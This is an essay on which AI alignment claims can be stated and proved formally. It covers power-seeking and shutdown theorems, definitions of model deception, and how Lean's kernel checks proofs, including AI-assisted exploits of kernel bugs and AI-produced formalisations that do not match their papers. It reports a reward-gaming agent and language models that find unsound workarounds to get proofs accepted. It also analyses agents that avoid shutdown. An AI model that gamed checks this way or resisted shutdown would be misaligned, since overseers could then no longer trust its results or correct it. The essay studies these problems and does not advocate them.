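# Which claims in AI alignment research can be stated formally, and what checks the rest

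## The question and the kinds of claim it concerns

AI alignment research studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend, why they sometimes do something else, and how to build systems that people can rely on. Its results do not all rest on the same kind of support. Some are theorems, and a computer can check the proof of a theorem line by line. Much of the rest consists of experiments on particular systems, together with arguments that people can only read and weigh. Consider three claims of the sort the field deals in:

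- "Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in this environment."
- "This network never outputs a string from list B."
- "This model is not deceiving us."

The shutdown claim is a theorem. The list claim is precise, but it may be impossible to prove. The deception claim has no agreed formal meaning, so nobody can yet try to prove it. All three are alignment claims (claims about whether, why or how an AI system does what people intend), and a reader who saw them together in a safety report could easily think they were equally well established.

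### Trained models and what people claim about them

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. What a network computes depends on its weights, a list of numbers that can run to many billions. Developers start with random weights, run the network on many examples, and use an algorithm that adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve a score. The result is a trained model. An engineer who wants to know why an ordinary program did something can usually find the responsible lines of code. A trained model has only its weights, and working out what they do is an unsolved research problem.

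The score is also a problem because it is only a proxy for what the developers want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) recalls an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering, which earned a high score. A high score therefore does not by itself show that a system does what its developers intended, and alignment claims need some other support.

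A language model is a trained model that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software draws one token, appends it and repeats until an end marker appears. Writing p for the prompt and t₁ … tₙ for the response, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define the probability that a model M produces that response as

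μₚ(t₁ … tₙ) = P_M(t₁ | p) × P_M(t₂ | p t₁) × … × P_M(tₙ | p t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

A computer can calculate every factor on the right from the weights, so the list claim can be stated mathematically as μₚ(s) = 0 for every prompt p and every response s that contains a string from B.

### A precise claim that may have no proof

Read literally, the list claim is probably false of any ordinary language model. The usual design gives every token a probability above zero at every step, so every banned string has some chance of appearing. Similarly, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) says that a small probability of undesired responses remains even after alignment training. The list claim could be repaired by requiring the probability of a banned string to stay below one in a billion, or by considering only the response produced by always picking the likeliest token. Both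 versions are still precise, and either could be true.

Testing gives only limited support. If 10,000 random responses contain no banned string, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided that people use the model as the testers did. A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 300 responses with a banned string in every million.

A proof would have to cover all prompts, and there are too many to try. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. A checker that can only feed in prompts and look at the outputs must, in the worst case, try a number of them proportional to the total. A checker that exploits the network's structure might do better, but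 this can't be counted on at the scale of a modern language model. The obstacle here is computing time. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows when a question about transformers, the network design behind current language models, becomes impossible for any algorithm to settle in every case. The question is whether any input at all makes an encoder, a text-reading variant of the transformer, accept. No algorithm can always answer it for idealised encoders. If the input has a maximum length, or the arithmetic a fixed number of digits, an algorithm exists, but it may take too long to be useful.

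People can prove narrower claims. Wadhwa and colleagues compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response passes a stated check, for one prompt at a time. Another option is to leave the network alone and filter its output. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) count a fixed set of banned phrasings among the rules that a filter can enforce exactly. Such a filter makes the list claim provable for the whole product. The claim remains unproven for the network itself, which anyone who obtains the weights can run without the filter. Amer and colleagues add that enforcing a rule perfectly does not show that it is the right rule. For example, if B lists the phrases of a dangerous recipe, a paraphrase of the recipe can still pass the filter.

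### A claim with no agreed definition

The claim "this model is not deceiving us" is hard to state formally, let alone prove. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Applying this definition requires saying what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think that this is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may be no fact that settles it.

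Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot do otherwise. An opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe, and would act differently against a different opponent. Only the bluff is strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

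The Alice model would seem to count as deceptive under another definition. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) sets out several published definitions, some of which depend on intention or belief, and adopts one that leaves beliefs aside and looks at observable behaviour, such as giving fabricated information. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares a new numerical measure of deception with four earlier ones and finds that the new one agrees better with human judgements. Each of these measures is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. A researcher could perhaps even prove a theorem about one of them, but the proof would not settle whether the theorem was about deception.

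### Four questions

For any alignment claim, then, it helps to ask four things separately.

1. Can anyone state the claim formally, in a language so precise that a machine could check a proof of it?
2. Can anyone prove the formal statement?
3. Does the formal statement mean what its authors intended? A good match between the two is faithfulness.
4. Do its assumptions hold of the real system? A premise that links a theorem to the world, for instance that an agent always acts optimally, is a modelling assumption.

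A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next, as the shutdown claim shows. The claim comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which describes an agent's world as a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. "Most" reward functions favour one option over another if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its numbers among the states favour the first option as favour the second.

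A toy case illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three places: room 1, room 2 or "off". Their rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. "Off" receives the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four. Adding more rooms increases the proportion of orders in which it does so. Turner and colleagues prove the general version, so the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes.

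Thorstad objects on question 3. Most readers take the theorem to show that advanced AI systems will tend to resist being switched off. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can wander among but never leave. The same mathematics then implies that going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. In the toy case, keeping the two rooms but replacing "off" with a ten-state Dreamland would cut the share of shuffles under which the agent ends up in a room from four in six to two in twelve. If one accepts that agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy remedy. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see its states as much the same and value them accordingly, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents do. The proof is valid either way, but the example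 shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, which must be decided before anything is proved. Turner and colleagues had themselves remarked that some shuffles may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

On question 4, the paper acknowledges that its theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments, whereas in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment, and trained systems rarely act optimally. It also cautions that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) narrows the gap somewhat by replacing the optimal agent with a trained one facing a new situation. It concludes that the agent would avoid shutdown under n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training, where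 n is the number of states it could settle in instead. With two rooms, that is again two thirds. This result also needs simplifying assumptions, so somebody still has to check whether they hold for a given system.

### Proofs, experiments and arguments

Each of the four questions needs a different kind of check. A proof settles question 2 for every case the definitions cover, including cases nobody has tried. Question 3 usually requires conceptual argument, in which people consider examples such as Dreamland and try to agree on what the examples show. Question 4 mostly involves empirical claims, which observation or experiment can settle.

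In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides the whole field along similar lines, by how people can evaluate a piece of work. The easiest work to evaluate is measured by a number, and people check whether it went up. Next is what Carlsmith calls normal science, where researchers rely on experiments that can contradict their claims and on formal methods, mainly mathematics. Much alignment research belongs here, such as the finding that language models become notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code. The rest is conceptual research, where experiments and proofs help little and people can test a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about alignment and early proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate one another.

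The division depends on which tests are available, not on how much thought the work took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could check its predictions, so it does not count as conceptual research on Carlsmith's definition. Work can also change category, as some early speculation about deceptive AI did once models were capable enough to experiment on. Carlsmith classes attempts to formalise agency as conceptual, which seems right, because a proof can show what follows from a definition of agency but not whether the definition captures agency.

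The question has become pressing because AI systems now do alignment research themselves. Human experts are slow and scarce by comparison, as Carlsmith stresses, so the amount of work that needs checking can grow much faster than the number of people able to check it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part of this research, because experiment has worked well in other sciences. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system just to see whether it misbehaves, so experiments have to target proxies, and that deciding what a proxy result implies takes fallible judgement. They expect errors to slip through as a result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI systems worked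 on ten known kinds of failure, acknowledges that its own evaluations are also only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and that the success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

For the part of the field that mathematics covers, proof assistants offer a way round the shortage of human checkers. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof as fast as the proofs arrive. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors that AI models already make. A tired referee might well accept such a proof, but the kernel would reject it. This check settles only question 2, so somebody still needs to judge the definitions and assumptions of each accepted theorem.

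## How a proof checker stops false results from spreading

A false lemma in a published paper can do damage for years, as mathematicians use it to prove further results and others build on those. Every result that depends on the lemma is then unsupported. A proof assistant prevents most of this spread because its kernel must check the lemma's proof before anyone can treat the lemma as proved in a later argument.

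### From a proof to a checked theorem

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, explain that it treats proofs as a kind of data. In programming, a type says what sort of thing an object is. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that expects a number won't accept a word. In Lean each statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement. Here are two small theorems in three lines:

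```
theorem and_swap {p q : Prop} (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
theorem and_swap_twice {p q : Prop} (h : p ∧ q) : p ∧ q := and_swap (and_swap h)
```

Here p and q stand for any two statements, and ∧ means "and". The first theorem turns a proof h of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p" by joining the two halves of h in the opposite order. The last line applies that theorem twice, which restores the original order.

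An accepted theorem goes through four steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes a statement and a proof.
2. Lean's front end turns the proof into a proof term, a complete object with every step spelled out. In the example the author wrote the term almost directly. More often authors write tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and each tactic runs a program that searches for part of the term. None of this software has to be reliable.
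3. The kernel, about 8,000 lines of C++ in the official version, works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement.
4. If they match, Lean stores the theorem under its name and later proofs can use it. Otherwise Lean reports an error.

Suppose the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, which keeps the halves in their old order. That term has the type p ∧ q, but the theorem promises q ∧ p, so Lean rejects it. The file no longer builds, and neither does any file that imports it. Changing an accepted result can also stop files from building. Freer and Subramanian repeat an example from the mathematician Terence Tao, in which someone improves a constant in a theorem from 12 to 11. They edit the number, and Lean flags the later lemmas that need review.

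### Five properties of the barrier

Five properties of this procedure keep people from building on a false lemma.

1. Every result must pass. An eminent author gets no exemption, and neither does a step that looks obvious. Authors can leave a gap by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning, but the gap stays on record.
2. Checking is cheap. Mathlib, the community's shared library, held more than 266,000 theorems in March 2026. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for proof checkers, the official kernel gets through Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time. The fastest checker takes about one minute.
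3. Nobody has to trust the author. The search for a proof can be as erratic as one likes, since only the finished term counts.
4. Lean records what each result depends on. The command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem, however far back it entered. A finished proof normally lists nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, describe a lemma that matches its source paper exactly but depends, through other results, on a `sorry`.
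5. Accepted results combine safely. People can apply a theorem without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they have met its conditions.

Journal refereeing has these properties only weakly. Referees are slow and rarely check every line, and citations seldom identify the lemma the new proof needs. No kernel can check experiments on trained models, so researchers have to look for substitutes. But theorems about alignment can get the full benefit of a proof checker, and at least one debate protocol already has a Lean proof.

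### Bugs in the checker

All this depends on the kernel being correct. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to a security notice from Openwall (2026), both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the false disproof.

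The Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel's bug involved inductive types, which are data types that an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. When one such definition contains another, as in a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees, the kernel replaces the inner type with an auxiliary copy and checks the copy. The copy omitted any parameter of the inner type that played no part in the data, so the kernel never checked it. Kumar's file hid an ill-formed expression in such a parameter. Nanoda did check that expression, but it had a different bug. The expression extracted a component from a structured object, and nanoda did not verify the name of the object's type in expressions of that kind.

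On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof and from which any statement can be proved. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported it, and Lean's release note (2026) for the corrected version has the same date. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier, so only an outdated copy accepted the file. The exploit is now permanently in the arena as Lean's test *nested-unused-param*, which an old official kernel fails and the current one passes. It is one of 97 invalid proofs that the arena runs against more than thirty checkers.

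An honest author would have been very unlikely to trigger the bug, since doing so required a program that bypassed the front end and passed a definition directly to the kernel. Getting an invalid proof past both checkers also required two separate faults. However, using several checkers adds protection only to the extent that they were written independently. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its handling of inductive types was ported from the official code.

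Others have used AI to find holes of this kind. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a different kernel bug, which was fixed in a release on 22 July. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that the security firm found with GPT-5.6 in the routine that extracts parts of text strings. The flaw was outside the kernel, but it made Lean mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the Collatz episode, "This is going to keep happening." A model can exploit such flaws without intending to deceive anyone. Freer and Subramanian warn that a language model trying to get its code accepted will find workarounds, whether or not they are sound.

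Still, recovering from a kernel bug is far easier than recovering from an error in the literature. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can use it to recheck everything it accepted before, and proofs that relied on the bug will fail. Most of the danger comes before anyone notices the bug. A false technical lemma might go unnoticed for longer than a disproof of a famous conjecture, which attracts suspicion at once. Some developers therefore try to prove the checkers correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) has done so for parts of a kernel written in Lean, and found a soundness bug in the process.

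### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

The kernel has no access to what the author meant, so the faithfulness of a formal statement has to be checked another way. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example in which an AI system formalises "3/2 = 1.5" but doesn't specify that the numbers are fractions. Lean treats them as natural numbers, where division rounds down, and the system ends up proving 3/2 = 1.

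A much larger case followed OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and OpenAI's result is that a smooth solution can break down in finite time. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not match.

One mismatch concerns an auxiliary estimate. For a given function F, the proof needs a function N⁻¹F that solves a certain differential equation with F as its input, and it needs to know that this solution is well behaved. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are then:

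- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses four further derivatives of F and the Lean code uses five. The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion. Both arguments break F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is just fast enough for a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean code uses an existing lemma based on the fourth power, so it needs one more derivative. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound on a pressure term, where the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

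The Lean theorem remains valid. Bastounis and colleagues say that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore safely build on the Lean theorem, but anyone who takes the four-derivative estimate from the paper is using a claim that the kernel did not check.

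Such mismatches are easy to produce, because an AI system that has to deliver a Lean proof succeeds as soon as Lean accepts one. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to put this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra found the correct roots and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

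### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. For one particular e, it defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then defines rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and gives the identity (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

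The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. Lean still accepts a careless translation, because its function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so rₑ becomes 1 and the identity holds. A faithful translator would have to notice that the original sentence refers to a number that does not exist.

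When k is at least nine and the list contains every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, no algorithm can decide for every e whether nₑ exists. This is true even if the algorithm is given answers to the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops. The proof uses the classical result that for any program there is a polynomial that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. For this polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs for ever on some input, so deciding whether nₑ exists would also decide whether the program stops on every input, which is strictly harder than the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues construct problems at every finite level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty by adding more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition.

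The theorem rules out a translator that always either translates faithfully or correctly reports that no faithful translation exists. It doesn't rule out translating any particular paper, and it doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". One could also add "if nₑ exists" to the formal statement without settling whether it does, but that changes the textbook's claim. The polynomials that make the problem so hard were constructed for that purpose, and the Navier–Stokes mismatches don't involve them.

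Results in practice are better evidence about current translators. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had turned 26 textbooks into some 45,000 verified Lean declarations. It relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept their meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote several members of the Lean community who looked at the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, could not find any accurate translations in a book for which Meta had reported that 56 per cent of the target statements were translated into Lean.

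A misstated definition in a shared library could still spread an error. Every later theorem that used the definition would be valid but about the wrong thing.

### What a person still has to read

Human readers can't go through millions of lines, so Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Compass, picks out what they need to read. It starts from a chosen theorem and collects the definitions that its statement mentions, then whatever those definitions mention, and so on. It skips anything that appears only inside the proof of a theorem, since the kernel has already checked that part. In a formalisation of Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, this cut the items to read for one main theorem from 227 to 14. For Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, it cut them from 1,963 to 5. The reduction averaged only 27 per cent in a cryptography project that consisted mostly of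 definitions. The method also assumes that Mathlib's own definitions are correct.

Lean Compass would have skipped the four-derivative estimate, which is fine for a reader who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes theorem is stated correctly. Someone who wants to rely on the whole paper needs an item-by-item comparison, which LeanTrail, a tool by Venturim and colleagues, attempts to provide. For each lemma, theorem or definition in a paper, it finds candidate counterparts in the Lean code, and a language model judges whether any of them has the same meaning. A separate program then follows the dependencies to check whether the proof is complete. The language model doesn't affect this second step, so its mistakes can't make an unproved result look proved.

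LeanTrail gave the right verdict on about 92 per cent of 98 items from three projects, whether it used Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Sol. With Gemini, 18 per cent of the items it reported as fully formalised were not. It never made that mistake with GPT-6 Sol, but it recognised only about half of the items that were fully formalised. There were only seven such items, so these last figures are rough. Venturim and colleagues say that a person should confirm each favourable verdict.

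### When a hypothesis turns out to be false

Many theorems have the form "if H, then C", where H is sometimes an unproved conjecture. In computer science, H was often the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Roughly, the hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Computer scientists showed that, if this is true, many other problems have no fast algorithm either. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the hypothesis.

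In Lean, a theorem of this sort would begin `theorem slow (h : ETH) : LowerBound`. It is a function that takes a proof of the hypothesis and returns a proof of the lower bound. After the hypothesis is disproved, the kernel still accepts the theorem, but nobody can supply the proof it takes as input. A false premise implies everything, so one can now prove just as easily that the hypothesis implies the opposite of the lower bound. Both implications are true, but neither shows how long the problem takes to solve. The lower bound may still hold, but the old theorem no longer supports it.

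When an author states the assumption in the theorem, as above, everyone who uses the theorem can see it and must either prove it or assume it too. An author can instead declare the assumption as an axiom, which later proofs can use without mentioning it. If someone then added a formal disproof of the assumption to that library, False would be provable, and every result that relied on the axiom would be worthless. Running `#print axioms` on each result would still show which ones relied on it.

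The modelling assumptions of alignment theorems can also fail, but less visibly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a mathematical statement, so a proof could refute it. Evidence that a trained model does not act optimally would come from experiments, and Lean would still accept theorems that assume it does.

### A proof that nobody had read

Proving a conjecture confirms at once all the results that depend on it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis, a premise of many earlier results. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In Lean, the author of a conditional theorem only has to supply the new proof as the theorem's missing input.

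Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found that proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It has about 17 million lines of Lean. In Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says that, written out on paper, it would be far too long for any human to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the day after its release.

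They could be so quick partly because a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll had written it for Mathlib the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to fit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human readers therefore only had to check a short definition that experts had been able to inspect for more than a year.

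Several checkers then went through the proof itself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on an exported file containing only proof terms and no program that could interfere with the checking. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own verification, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Nanoda needed about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. The proof used only the three standard axioms, so it did not assume the hypothesis. An error would now require unnoticed bugs in all of these programs. Two checkers did fail together in the Collatz episode, but on a file built to exploit them, and both bugs have been fixed.

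Alpöge published no conventional paper, so there was no text that could differ from the code, but there will be as people explain the proof. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft account of the proof's methods. The certificate doesn't cover such accounts. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, observed that no human yet fully understands the proof. Other mathematicians can still import the theorem and build on it now, whereas under ordinary refereeing they would have had to wait until somebody understood it.

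## Theorems about power-seeking

People can follow the proofs of the theorems about power-seeking without a computer, but they disagree about what the theorems mean. By contrast, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 is too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians agree about what it proves.

The theorems grew out of the idea of instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Sceptics replied that the idea projects human drives onto machines. Turner and colleagues tried to find out how much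 of it follows from mathematics alone.

### A definition of power

The setting is again a finite world of states, actions and rewards. Its technical name is a Markov decision process, and it is the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). An action leads from the current state to a next one, or to one of several with fixed probabilities, and these depend only on the current state and the action. If R is the reward function, an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … collects

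R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 only immediate rewards matter, and with γ near 1 the distant future matters almost as much as the present. An optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible, and V*(s) stands for that largest value when the agent starts from state s.

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each reward function stands for a goal, V*(s) shows how well a perfect agent could do at that goal from s, and an average over many goals shows how good a position s is in general. Their definition, which they write in capitals, adds two corrections:

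POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has POWER 1/2, because the agent receives the same random reward at every step. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and remain there, its current state has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. If it can visit the neighbouring state only every other step, the POWER is about 7/12 when the discount factor γ is near 1.

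These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If every goal in it rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER. A general result therefore has to be about "most" sets of goals, and Turner and colleagues get one by shuffling the rewards among the states.

### The two main results

Each policy, followed from a state s, gives a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. The lists for all policies describe everything the agent can do from s. State s contains a copy of another state s′ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every list available from s′ into one available from s. Apart from the labels, the agent can then do everything from s that it can do from s′.

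1. **More options mean more POWER.** If s contains a copy of s′, then for every discount rate and every starting set of goals, at least as many shuffles give s the greater POWER as give it to s′.
2. **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose the futures that follow action a contain a copy of those that follow action a′, and the agent can enter neither group of futures by any other route. Then at least as many shuffles favour a as favour a′.

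If the larger set also contains a genuinely new option, one that would be uniquely best for some goal, the reverse statements are false.

Few environments are symmetrical enough for these results to apply directly. A weaker condition suffices for an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward, because only the places where it can settle for good need to be compared. The shutdown theorem uses this version to show that, for any given place, most reward functions lead the agent to settle somewhere else. A robot might still pass through an ordinary place or pause there, but it can't leave shutdown, so an agent that will settle elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where one direction leads to a ghost and "game over" while the others lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, even though most of them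 are nothing like the game's usual score.

### Counting end states

The toy case in which four of the six orderings favour avoiding shutdown also contains the idea of the general proof. Here the agent can choose shutdown or enter a room with two end states, A and B:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | room |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shutdown |
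| 1 | 3 | 2 | room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | room |

If an ordering of the rewards favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with A's or with B's gives an ordering that favours the room. No two of these swaps give the same ordering, so at least twice as many orderings favour the room as favour shutdown.

Thorstad's Dreamland objection uses the same method to reach the opposite result. It replaces shutdown with five Dreamland states, which makes seven possible end states. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on each, so five sevenths of the orderings now favour the shutdown side, although the room has not changed.

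Defenders of the theorem can partly answer this objection. The theorem counts the futures an agent can choose between, not the states an engineer has written down. If a computer picked one of five exit codes at random when the agent shut down, shutdown would still be a single option. Dreamland changes the count only because the agent keeps some control inside it, and an agent that is really off has none. But Thorstad is right that counting options ignores how much they differ. The theorem gives a choice between two kinds of imaginary sheep the same weight as a choice between two careers, and an agent with sensible goals would not.

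### The error of 2019

The two main results do not show that optimal agents head for the states with the most POWER, though it is easy to conflate them into that simpler claim. Turner made roughly this mistake in a 2019 blog post presenting an early version of the work. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the theorem did not support this reading, and Turner published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

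The correction uses an example that Shah suggested. A student can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college afterwards, so trade school leaves all three careers open, while college leaves only two. If the rewards of the careers are random numbers between 0 and 1, and only careers carry a reward, the far-sighted POWER of trade school is 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers, and that of college is 2/3. But the best career is one of the two college careers two times out of three, and a student who wants one of those has no reason to go to trade school first, so most students should choose college even though it has less POWER.

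POWER averages how well the agent can do across goals, whereas the theorem about optimal actions counts the goals for which an action is best. Trade school, for example, raises the average because it helps some students a lot, but it delays most students.

The theorem behind the misreading compared groups of possible futures by how much each contributed to a state's POWER. As one commenter summarised it, if one group contributes 2K times as much as another, it must be at least K times as likely to contain the optimal future. But a future's contribution depends on how often that future is optimal, so one would have to know the answer beforehand to use the theorem for prediction. Turner called this relationship "a bit tautological" and softened the claims, but knew of no incorrect proof. The remaining results were narrower, namely that far-sighted agents mostly stay alive in Pac-Man and put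 off the end of a game of noughts and crosses.

Turner and colleagues formalized the correction in their 2021 paper, proving that an action can lead to more POWER and yet be optimal less often. Their example uses the same figures as the college example. The action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability 1/3, against 2/3 for the alternative. They also describe a common situation in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal more often. If an agent must choose between two separate regions, and the states where it can settle in one include a copy of those in the other, then choosing the first region will tend to give a far-sighted agent more POWER and be optimal more often.

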